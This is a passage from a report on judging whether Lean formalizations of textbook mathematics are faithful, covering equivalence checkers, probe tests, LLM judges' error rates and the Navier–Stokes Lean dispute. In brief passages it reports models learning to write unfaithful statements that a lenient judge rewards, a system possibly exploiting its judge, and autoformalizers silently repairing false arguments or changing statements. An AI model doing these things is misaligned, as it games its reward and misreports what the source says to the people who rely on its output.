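`VersionA` is the usual definition of a continuous function. The distance δ comes after the point `x`, so it may depend on `x`. In `VersionB`, one δ has to work at every point, so the function must be uniformly continuous, which is a stronger property. The function x² satisfies `VersionA` but not `VersionB`. A function such as sine satisfies both, so a correct proof about it would not reveal the mistake.

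Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. Suppose that a book states that every strictly increasing, bounded sequence of real numbers converges, and the translator writes `ℕ → ℕ`, a sequence of natural numbers, instead of `ℕ → ℝ`. The assumptions then allow any conclusion:

```lean
example (a : ℕ → ℕ) (h₁ : StrictMono a)
    (h₂ : ∃ M, ∀ n, a n ≤ M) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

`StrictMono a` means that the sequence is strictly increasing. Such a sequence of natural numbers goes up by at least 1 at each step, so it eventually passes every bound `M`. No sequence satisfies both assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction. Someone could therefore replace this `sorry` with a valid proof, and the same argument would prove that the sequence converges. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. Its proof is easy to find, which a careless reader might take as a sign that the translation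 is good.

A translator who lacks a concept can also invent an empty one:

```lean
def IsCompactKahler (M : Type) : Prop := True
```

This definition makes everything a compact Kähler manifold. A theorem concluding that something is such a manifold becomes trivial, and a theorem assuming it becomes a much stronger claim than the one in the book. Lean does not check whether a definition matches its name. Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, remarked in a 2022 Lean community discussion that nothing prevents a user from defining the rational numbers and calling them the reals. This fault matters for MathAtlas because models given the detailed prompts were told to write any missing background themselves.

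The last example concerns a statement that is more general than its source. A book proves a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) for real numbers, and the translator writes this:

```lean
example {R : Type} [CommRing R] (a b : R) :
    a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = (a - b) * (a + b) := by
  ring
```

`[CommRing R]` means that `R` is a commutative ring, a system in which addition, subtraction and multiplication obey the usual rules. The real numbers form a commutative ring, so the book's theorem follows at once from the formal statement. Whether the translation is faithful depends on its purpose. A grader who wants exactly the book's claim could mark it wrong, but it is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true. Mathlib's contributors prefer general statements, so models that learned from Mathlib may well produce them. In a definition, however, extra generality is an error, because a definition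 of "group" that omits inverses covers things that are not groups.

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found faults like these in existing benchmarks, including dropped assumptions, changed domains and vacuous statements. Mohammad and Sheikh sort unfaithful statements into four classes, including changes to quantifiers and to assumptions. The four classes covered 94% of the unfaithful translations that people identified in a sample of 400 outputs from one autoformalizer.

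### Review by people

The most direct check is for someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean to compare the formal statement with the text. Liehr and colleagues say that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it. They trained their own research community with a game in which a language model translated a theorem twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

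Some benchmark builders have several reviewers check each formal statement. In *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted each Lean statement and revised it until it compiled. Another model and a human expert then compared its meaning with that of the original problem, and a second expert made the final check. The group produced 298 statements this way and postponed 23 other problems because Mathlib lacked the background they needed.

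Reviewers can still miss things, especially hidden conventions such as truncated subtraction. They also have to read every unfamiliar definition that the statement uses, and the definitions behind those. An ordinary lemma, unlike a famous conjecture, does not attract enough readers for this. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started on the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even with a cooperative author. MathAtlas has more than 40,000 definitions and statements, and each system produces a new translation of every item it attempts, so reviewing all the translations by hand was never practical.

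### Comparison with a trusted statement

If an expert has already written a correct Lean version, a program can try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to it. The obvious method, proving that each statement implies the other, accepts any two theorems that the program can prove, even if they are unrelated. For example, to prove "if 5 is prime, then √2 is irrational", a prover can ignore the number 5 and use Mathlib's theorem about √2. The test becomes less reliable as provers improve, because they can prove more theorems without using the hypothesis.

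The BEq method tries to prevent this by restricting the prover. It assumes one statement as a theorem, with `sorry` as its proof, and tries to derive the other. Lean first searches for a single fact that completes the proof. If that fails, a language model attempts the proof using only eleven permitted tactics. The proof must also mention the assumed theorem by name. BEq+, which Poiroux and colleagues developed, replaces the model with fixed strategies, so the same pair of statements always gets the same result.

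Li and colleagues found that these restrictions are not enough. A permitted tactic can still finish the proof from library facts alone, and a proof can mention the assumed statement without needing it. They assembled 100 pairs of non-equivalent statements to test for this, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them as equivalent.

Their own method, SemantEq, restricts the proof itself. One statement has to turn into the other through a chain of permitted steps, and another chain has to lead back. There are four kinds of step:

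- rearranging the logic, for example by changing the order of two assumptions;
- rewriting part of a statement with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, which can turn x + y = z into y + x = z;
- changing variables, for example by replacing a general variable with a particular value;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of the conclusion or adding an assumption.

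None of these steps allows a prover to establish one statement without using the other. A program checks the proof term to see whether the proof followed the rules.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on 1,303 pairs of statements from an existing test set, after correcting some of its labels. All the pairs that SemantEq's automatic search accepted were equivalent, as were 95.8% of those that BEq+ accepted. The search accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs, and BEq+ accepted 61.8%. With almost nine times as much computing time, the search accepted at most three more pairs. In a separate experiment, a language model wrote the proofs and a program audited them. With the best prompt, this approach accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of 104 non-equivalent ones. Without the audit, the model proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs under two of the four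 prompts.

A rejection therefore means only that the program found no acceptable proof. Acceptance doesn't guarantee a correct translation either, because a translation that repeats a mistake in the trusted statement will pass. MathAtlas has no trusted statements, so none of these methods could grade translations of its items unless experts first wrote a Lean version of each one.

### Testing consequences

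Mohammad and Sheikh propose a check that needs no trusted Lean version. A language model suggests other claims, called probes, that should or should not follow from the original sentence. The system translates the probes into Lean and tries to prove or refute the implications between them and the candidate formalization. It also checks claims that should imply the candidate, since a candidate that is too strong has all the right consequences and some extra ones.

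To produce useful probes, the researchers damage the sentence in a known way, for example by swapping two quantifiers. They then ask the model for claims that follow from the original but not from the damaged version, or vice versa. For the definitions of continuity above, a good probe would be the claim that x² has the property.

On the researchers' own benchmark of 2,183 pairs, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model acting as judge detected 63.3% of the unfaithful statements. The benchmark somewhat favours the method because the probes target the same kinds of error that the benchmark's labels describe.

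This test has the same problem as provable equivalence. If the candidate is a provable theorem, its provable consequences are all the theorems that Lean can prove, whatever the candidate means. The test can distinguish two true theorems only because the prover stops after 30 seconds, before it can prove most claims from scratch. A much stronger prover could make the test less reliable. The probes also pass through an autoformalizer, so if it mistranslates a term the same way in the probe and the candidate, the two will agree. Mohammad and Sheikh identify a type of error that their probes cannot detect, in which the candidate uses a different convention from the text but every probe gives the same result.

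### A model as judge

MathAtlas could use a language model as a judge because a model can compare a Lean statement directly with the textbook passage, without a trusted translation or a proof. However, the judge provides no mechanically checkable evidence for its verdict, and it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the Lean statement.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the MathAtlas researchers' decision to check compilation with Lean and use a language model only to judge meaning. Yuan and colleagues gave language models some "junk theorems" collected by James Hanson, which are pieces of Lean code that compile although they look absurd or misleading. The models could often explain what the code meant but wrongly predicted that it would not compile.

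A judge's errors affect more than the score, because developers also use such judges to select training data or to reward a model during training. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained with a judge that accepts unfaithful statements learns to write them.

### The argument from ambiguity

Each of these checks can fail, and some researchers argue that a perfect check is impossible. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, published in October, argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their main example is a passage from an imaginary textbook. The author lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, picks one, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), and defines N as the least natural number n for which the equation

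p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is elementary algebra if N exists. But the equation might have a solution for every n, and then there is no N and no r. The argument runs as follows:

1. A trustworthy translator always gives an answer, which is either a faithful translation or a report that the passage has none.
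2. If N does not exist, the passage has no faithful translation.
3. The translator therefore has to determine, for every polynomial the author might pick, whether N exists.
4. No program can do this for all polynomials when k is 9 or more, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem.
5. More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to harder and harder problems, without limit.

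The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. The proof of step 4 uses the result that for any program, there is a polynomial equation in at most nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Bastounis and colleagues choose a polynomial for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when a certain program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. A device that solves the halting problem could determine whether the program stops on any single n, but there are infinitely many values of n to check.

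Difficulty here means the number of limits a calculation needs. The halting problem, which asks whether a program ever stops, needs one. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, answering "does not stop" until the program stops. The answers eventually settle on the right one, although an observer may never know that they have settled. Deciding whether N exists needs two limits, one inside the other. Step 5 adds more alternating layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition, and each layer requires one more limit. "Harder than any computational problem" means harder than any problem that a fixed, finite number of limits can solve.

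A developer might hope to avoid the difficulty by having a model propose translations until Lean accepts one. Bastounis and colleagues show how this goes wrong when p(n, x, y) is x + y − n. Here is a shortened version of their example:

```lean
noncomputable def N : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)

example : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  ring
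```

`sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, and `noncomputable` marks a definition that gives no method for calculating its value. Every n is a sum of two natural numbers, n + 0, so the set is empty and N should not exist. But `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set, so Lean takes N as 0 and r as 1, and accepts the proof.

### What the theorem means for textbook items

Steps 4 and 5 are proved results. The weak point is step 2, the claim that a passage about a nonexistent number has no faithful translation. A translator can write down what the author is relying on without knowing whether N exists. In Mathlib, `IsLeast S n` means that `n` is the least element of the set `S`. The translator can make this an assumption, so that the theorem applies to any `n` that fits the description, or assert in the statement that such an `n` exists. If no such `n` exists, the second Lean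 statement is false, which is a reasonable rendering of a passage that depends on a false belief. Bertrand Russell analysed phrases such as "the present King of France" in much this way in 1905.

Bastounis and colleagues could answer that they are concerned with translating whole texts, including proofs, into code that Lean accepts. The claim that N exists would then need a proof. But the translator can follow the book's proof or, if there is none, report that the author has left a gap. Neither task requires a general method for deciding whether N exists. MathAtlas does not score proofs, so the problem does not arise there in this form.

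The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that no single program can handle every polynomial in an infinite list, some of which encode arbitrary computer programs. A program could fail on that list and still translate every graduate textbook in print correctly. The proof gives no minimum error rate for ordinary material and no reason to think hard cases are common in it. Textbook authors normally show that an object exists before they use it. Step 1 also requires the translator to always answer, which is stricter than most users need, since a system that sometimes replied "unsure" would be useful. The low scores on MathAtlas have a more ordinary cause, which is that most of the translations did not compile.

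The `sInf` example is more relevant to textbooks than the theorem. Mathlib uses default values for many common operations. For instance, it sets the derivative to 0 at points where a function isn't differentiable, and the integral to 0 when a function isn't integrable. A translator who omits the assumption that a function is differentiable may get code that compiles but doesn't mean what the author intended.

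Ordinary ambiguity is also common. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) treats it as a separate problem from mistranslation, because two different formal statements can both be faithful to an ambiguous sentence. For example, whether "Let n be a natural number" allows n to be 0 depends on the author. The choice can change whether a theorem is true, but a reader can settle it by checking the book's conventions.

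### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Bastounis and colleagues apply their criticism to a prominent case involving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that they do not, because a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. An internal model produced the written proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

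According to Bastounis and colleagues, the Lean proof departs from the written one in at least two places. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation NΦ = F, where N is now a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a known function. The lemma limits the size of the solution Φ and its derivatives:

- written proof: ‖Φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean proof: ‖Φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F. The difference comes from an infinite sum in each proof. In the written proof, the terms shrink like the third power of a frequency, which is just enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma with a fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.

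The other mismatch is in a bound on an integral involving pressure, used in a proof that two solutions must be equal. The written bound depends only on the local size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, because the Lean proof uses a different inequality, which involves a derivative. Neither bound directly implies the other. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

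Bastounis and colleagues found these differences by checking both versions manually and asking GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. They predict that OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, has similar mismatches, but they have not examined it in detail. Neither OpenAI nor Lean users appear to have published a reply.

A simpler example in the same paper shows how such differences arise. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked for that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will tend to repair or replace a bad argument, so its success is not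 evidence that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, an article on a Greek technology site, wrongly presented the mismatches as casting doubt on the validity of OpenAI's proof. If the final Lean statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the theorem holds, however it was proved. The mismatches mean that the written paper needs ordinary peer review. For example, a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in its stronger form cannot rely on the Lean code for it.

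Scientific American reported at the time of the announcement that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is a fair description of the Lean proof but not of the written paper. In its repository description, copied in CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI promises Lean versions of the "results presented" in the two papers, which could mean the main theorems or every lemma.

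According to the repository description, the final Lean theorems correspond to statements C and D in the Clay Institute's official formulation, both of which allow an external force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, an article from 21 September, reports that most specialists are more interested in fluids with no such force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot extend to that case. According to Luis Silvestre, an expert Howlett quotes, "The Clay Problem is settled", but the main problem about the equations is not. The complaint is about the official problem itself, so a perfectly faithful translation would not answer it.

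In MathAtlas, a formal statement is judged only on whether it means what the text says. If Lemma 8.6 were one of its items, the Lean version with the extra derivative would count as unfaithful, even though it was good enough for the proof of the main theorem.

### What a reader still has to check

According to the Lean manual, blue double check marks beside a theorem mean that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The manual also warns that Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the intended one.

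Software can detect most ways of faking a proof. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* page, `#print axioms` should list no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. This check would have exposed some false proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, where a bug in an old version of Lean had inserted `sorry` without a warning. Other faults need stronger tools. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one such bug, now fixed, which was outside the kernel and made a nonsensical proof appear as checked.

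For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean manual recommends a program called Comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file, with `sorry` as its proof, and Comparator checks that the submitted code proves that same theorem. This prevents an AI system from changing the statement without being noticed, and OpenAI provides instructions for checking its Navier–Stokes code this way. But the trusted file can also be wrong or incomplete. The entry for *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* in Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns that the package's statements of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem are incomplete and not valid targets for a proof.

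A reader can therefore skip the proof, however long it is, but has to examine the statement and everything that gives it meaning:

- The types, assumptions and order of quantifiers should match the text. Assumptions can also come from variables declared earlier in the file, and Rute warns that inconsistent ones placed there can make a false theorem look proved.
- Every definition outside Mathlib needs reading, along with the definitions it uses. A good test is to prove that a familiar example satisfies the definition and that a familiar counterexample does not.
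- Subtraction, division, least elements, derivatives and integrals may be returning default values in cases that the text excludes.
- At least one object should satisfy all the assumptions together, since otherwise the theorem is vacuous.
- If the written proof matters too, each lemma needs a separate comparison with its Lean version, and the written argument still needs a referee.

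## How errors by the automatic judge affect the scores

On MathAtlas, the language model CriticLean 32B judged whether each translation that compiled was also faithful. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) built this judge from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 4,000 mathematical statements paired with Lean translations, half of which were correct, and rewarded it when its verdict matched an expert's label.

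Training made the model stricter. On a test set of 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations, the original Qwen3-32B accepted 96.0% of the correct ones and rejected 75.2% of the incorrect ones. After training, it accepted 88.4% of the correct ones and rejected 85.6% of the incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 85.6% to 87.0%. Fifty of the incorrect translations did not compile, and the judge is never given such translations on MathAtlas.

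### Testing judges on graduate-level mathematics

That test set, CriticLeanBench, consists mostly of competition and university problems. Another, ConsistencyCheck from *ReForm*, has 859 items from miniF2F and ProofNet. To test whether judges are as accurate on harder material, Patel and colleagues built MA-Align, a set of 200 translations of MathAtlas definitions and statements. gpt-oss-120b wrote the translations, all of which compile, and people labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers chose the items to balance the two labels more evenly, so that a judge could not score well by always giving the same answer.

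The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human labels:

| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | CriticLeanBench | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 14B | 81.7% | 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean 32B | 82.6% | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ReForm's prompt | 84.9% | 85.4% | 76% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

gpt-oss-120b was highly accurate on the easier sets and did better than CriticLean 32B on ConsistencyCheck, but its accuracy was only 61% on the MA-Align statements, where it was judging its own translations.

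GPT-5.2 was the most accurate judge on MA-Align. Patel and colleagues suspect that its advantage came partly from its prompt, which contained examples from MathAtlas. They chose CriticLean 32B for the main experiments because GPT-5.2 is proprietary and expensive, whereas anyone can download CriticLean and repeat the grading. The gap between the two judges may be smaller than measured, because each score has a margin of error of roughly 8 points if MA-Align contains about 100 definitions and 100 statements.

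MA-Align tests the judge on only one system's output, and the judge may be more or less accurate on others. ReForm is a particular concern because its developers used CriticLean 14B to decide which translations to reward during training. If the 32B version shares weaknesses that ReForm learned to exploit, ReForm's score on MathAtlas is too high.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the true share of faithful translations can be calculated from the share it accepts. Let f be the true faithful share among translations that compile. Let Se, the judge's sensitivity, be the chance that it accepts a faithful translation, and let Sp, its specificity, be the chance that it rejects an unfaithful one. The share it accepts, j, is then

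j = f·Se + (1 − f)(1 − Sp)

The first term counts the faithful translations that the judge accepts, and the second counts the unfaithful ones it accepts by mistake. Solving for f gives

f = (j + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The judge accepted 48.4% of ReForm's compiling statements. Its accuracy on the MA-Align statements was 75%, and the simplest assumption is that Se and Sp are both 0.75:

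f = (0.484 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.234 / 0.5 = 0.468

So about 47% of ReForm's compiling statements would be faithful, almost the same as the judged share. When about half the statements are faithful and the two error rates are equal, false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel out. Since 19.0% of ReForm's translations compiled, about 8.9% of all its translations would be correct.

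The same assumption fails for Kimina. The judge accepted 8.4% of its compiling statements, and the formula gives

f = (0.084 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = −0.33

A judge that accepted 25% of unfaithful translations and 75% of faithful ones would accept at least 25% of any system's output. CriticLean accepted only 8.4% of Kimina's output, 12.7% of Herald's and 16.4% of ATLAS-L's, so those rates would imply a negative share of faithful translations, which is impossible. Assuming that CriticLean accepts faithful statements more readily than unfaithful ones, it wrongly accepted at most 8.4% of Kimina's unfaithful statements.

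An accuracy of 75% is therefore not enough to correct the scores. If a test set has equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful items, accuracy is the average of Se and Sp, and many pairs of values have the same average. For ReForm, they lead to very different results:

| Faithful accepted (Se) | Unfaithful rejected (Sp) | ReForm's true faithful share | ReForm's correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 16.8% | 3.2% |
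| 75% | 75% | 46.8% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 90% | 76.8% | 14.6% |

The result for Kimina would favour the last row if Sp were the same for every system. Sp would then have to be at least 91.6%, and Se could be at most 58.4%. At least 80% of ReForm's compiling statements would be faithful, and at least 15.2% of all its translations would be correct. However, the error rates may well differ between systems. Kimina's mistakes could be easier to spot, and ReForm's training could have made its mistakes harder to spot. To settle the question, people would have to label a sample of each system's output and count the two kinds of error separately.

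### A limit that does not depend on the judge

Only code that compiles can count as correct, so ReForm's true score is at most its compilation rate of 19.0%, even if the judge was wrong about every translation it rejected. The highest compilation rate for statements was Kimina's 27.3%, so every system that Patel and colleagues tested failed on at least 72.7% of them. By the same reasoning, every system failed on at least 71.5% of definitions. On MA-Hard, the subset with the deepest prerequisites, the best system's compilation rate was 14.6%.

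This limit does not guarantee a failure rate above 90%. ReForm's failure rate on statements would be below 90% if more than 52.6% of its compiling translations were faithful (0.526 × 19.0% = 10%). The judge rated 48.4% of them faithful, and an error of a few points is quite possible. It is safe to say that ReForm failed on over 80% of statements, but the claim of over 90% depends on the judge's accuracy.

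The compilation rates apply only to Lean 4.24.0. Mathlib's developers sometimes rename definitions, so code that failed in this version might compile in another.

### False rejections as models improve

When most translations are unfaithful, most rejections are right. As models improve, more of the rejections are mistakes, even if the judge stays the same. The judge wrongly rejects a share f(1 − Se) of the compiling translations and rightly rejects a share (1 − f)Sp. Mistakes therefore make up this proportion of all rejections:

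f(1 − Se) / [f(1 − Se) + (1 − f)Sp]

Dividing the top and bottom by f gives

(1 − Se) / [(1 − Se) + Sp·(1 − f)/f]

As f rises, (1 − f)/f falls towards zero and the whole expression rises towards 1. If Se and Sp are both 0.75, 4% of rejections are mistaken when 10% of the translations are faithful, 25% when half are, and 75% when 90% are. Such a judge would rate only 75% of a perfect translator's translations as faithful. It would also make progress look slower, because a 10-point gain in the true faithful share would raise the judged share by only 5 points.

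At the other extreme, if only 10% of the translations were faithful, three quarters of the ones the same judge accepted would be unfaithful.

False rejections are common on some graduate-level material. *ProofPatch* (2026), a paper on reviewing Lean statements, describes a language model that judged statements with 84.5% accuracy overall. The model flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, but only 40 of those flags were correct. On the other material, about 91% of its flags were correct. This difference may be because the graduate-level set contained more faithful statements or because the model understood the mathematics less well.

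*Beyond Compilation* reviewed the translations that its judges had rejected and tested the review method against human labels. Reviewing rejections matters more when two judges must both accept a translation, as they did there. If each judge accepts 75% of faithful translations and rejects 75% of unfaithful ones, and their errors are independent, the pair accepts only about 6% of unfaithful translations but also only 56% of faithful ones.

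### High agreement from a poor judge

A judge that agrees with experts most of the time can still be almost useless. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on AI agents' formalizations of theorems at postgraduate to research level. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged every item three times. The majority of these nine votes agreed with two human experts on 78.5% of the items.

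However, only 17.8% of these items were faithful, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts on 82.2%. The models accepted just 9.3% of the faithful items and, by calculation from the reported figures, about 7% of the unfaithful ones, so acceptance was very weak evidence that an item was faithful.

The models were much better at recognizing faithful translations of undergraduate problems from ProofNet, accepting 88.9% of them. Their overall agreement was 80.0%, but because 80% of the translations were faithful, accepting every translation would have produced the same score. MA-Align's labels are more balanced, which avoids much of this problem, so CriticLean's 75% on MA-Align is better evidence of skill than the 78.5% in Han and colleagues' test.

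### Errors in the human labels

A judge's accuracy is measured against human labels, which can also be wrong. The experts who labelled ConsistencyCheck found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written Lean statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. *ProofPatch* describes two Lean versions of an exercise from Ireland and Rosen's number theory textbook that had been wrongly marked as faithful. Both are false when n is 0, a case that the reference version excludes.

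Some of a judge's measured errors may be errors in the human labels. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) reports such label errors in a different task, matching existing Mathlib theorems to statements in the Stacks Project, a large online reference on algebraic geometry. The researchers reviewed 16 of the cases in which a model reported an exact match that contradicted the human annotations, and found that the model was right in 14.

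In other cases, the text shown to a judge, human or model, is not enough to decide whether a translation is faithful. One MA-Align item is an exercise from Serge Lang's *Algebra*, which asks for a proof that Nⁿ = 0 for every strictly upper triangular n × n matrix N. The Lean version covers only real matrices, which is too narrow because Lang allows entries from any commutative ring. The same translation would be faithful in a book about real matrices, and a judge who sees only the exercise can't tell which case applies.

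Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 122 MA-Align items in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, this time with the relevant context from the books. They labelled 42 as faithful and 80 as unfaithful. The imbalance may reflect which items they chose as well as any changes to the labels.

They also tested eight models on a larger set of 460 items that included these 122. The models had to link each part of the text to the corresponding Lean code and mark any mismatch, and one mismatch made the whole item unfaithful. With the context supplied, GPT-6 Astra's verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. It found every mismatch in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, but a judge can reject a translation after finding one.

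Without the context, Astra usually assumed a convention and gave a definite answer, labeling only 28.2% of the undecidable items as undecidable. CriticLean can answer only yes or no, so it has to guess on such items. Regrading MathAtlas with a newer model and the surrounding text would probably remove many of the judge's errors, but the 93.1% comes from a different mix of items and is not directly comparable with CriticLean's 75% and 80%.

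### Grading with proofs

Han and colleagues' method, SA-Pass, replaces the judge's verdict with proofs. It tests a candidate against simpler theorems, called shadows, that together are equivalent to the intended theorem. For example, the theorem "A implies both B and C" can be split into the shadows "A implies B" and "A implies C". The candidate passes if it implies each shadow and the shadows together imply it.

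SA-Pass agreed with the experts on 98.8% of the same agent outputs. It accepted 93.0% of the faithful items and no unfaithful ones. But an expert must first approve a correct Lean version of each theorem, and preparing the shadows then takes about ten minutes per theorem. For the roughly 33,000 statements in MathAtlas, preparing the shadows alone would take about 5,500 hours.

A cheaper test needs no trusted Lean version. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took 12,784 correct steps from worked solutions to school and olympiad problems. They had GPT-5.2 make a small change to each step so that it became false. An autoformalizer translated both versions, and an AI prover tried to prove or refute each translation. The test detects two faults:

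- error induction, when a true step becomes a false Lean statement;
- silent correction, when a false step becomes a true Lean statement.

In one example, a step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 was made false by replacing 45 with 51. Kimina translated x as a real number in the true version but as a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the resulting theorem was vacuous and therefore provable.

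Counting these faults gives a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful:

½ × (true steps refuted) + ½ × (false steps proved) + (translations that failed)

The terms are shares of the true steps, of the false steps, and of all steps. A weak prover misses some faults, which can only lower the bound. The method still depends on the altered steps being false. Three language models judged 97.8% of them false, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement on 95.9% of a sample of 219 items.

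Cornish and colleagues tested four specialized autoformalizers, including models from the Goedel, Herald and Kimina families, which MathAtlas also covers. All four often corrected errors silently. Goedel had the best overall result of the four but the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often. Cornish and colleagues think autoformalizers repair mistakes because they were trained to produce correct Lean statements.

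A system can do well on FaithformBench without being faithful. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The test is better at exposing failures, and part of it could be used on MathAtlas. Nearly all textbook theorems are true, so if a prover refutes a translation of one, the translation is almost certainly wrong, even if the judge marked it correct. Removing refuted translations from those that compile would give a tighter upper limit on each system's score than the compilation rate.

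## What a textbook item needs beyond its own text

Some MathAtlas items do not contain enough information to translate, so some translations would fail even with better grading. In the main tests, a system saw only the text of one item, not the rest of the book. That text may use a symbol without explaining it, cite another item without repeating it, or rely on a concept that Mathlib does not define.

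### Symbols, citations and concepts

Patel and colleagues' instructions for finding references include the sentence "M is compact iff G is abelian." A reader can guess that M is a space and G a group, but not how they are related. The textbook's author may have fixed a particular space at the start of the chapter and built G from it. If a translator treats M and G as arbitrary and unrelated, the Lean theorem compiles but is false.

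The example that asks for two fundamental matrices of the system "in Example 5.1.11" lacks something different. A fundamental matrix of a system x′ = A(t)x is a square matrix whose columns are independent solutions. A translator can write that definition without the book:

```lean
def IsFundamentalMatrix {n : ℕ}
    (A X : ℝ → Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, (X t).det ≠ 0 ∧
    ∀ i j, HasDerivAt (fun s => X s i j) ((A t * X t) i j) t
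```

The translator should then state that two different matrices `X` and `Y` satisfy the definition for the system's `A`. But `A` and its size `n` appear only in Example 5.1.11. Making up an `A` changes the problem, and letting `A` be arbitrary turns the exercise into a claim about every linear system. That claim fails when, for instance, the coefficients jump from one value to another.

The corollary about compact Kähler manifolds has the opposite problem. Its terms are standard, and a specialist can understand it without the book, but Lean needs a definition of each one. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a paper on building large Lean libraries, describes the difference using the notation

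Γ ⊢ p : τ

Γ is the formal context (the definitions and theorems already available), τ is a statement, and p is its proof. A theorem prover receives Γ and τ and looks for p. A statement translator produces τ, usually for a fixed Γ. When Mathlib lacks a concept the statement uses, the translator has to extend Γ before it can write τ.

Some of the information an item needs appears nowhere in the book. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report that authors sometimes rely on unstated conventions that may be clear only to experts. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation may mean an ordinary function or one of several weaker kinds of solution. The team wrote Lean versions of the main results of 50 papers from this leading journal. In seven papers, an AI audit found a missing assumption, usually trivial,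 without which the printed theorem was false. Feng and colleagues allow for such gaps when they test judges by listing separately any assumption the source never states.

### How far citations limit the score

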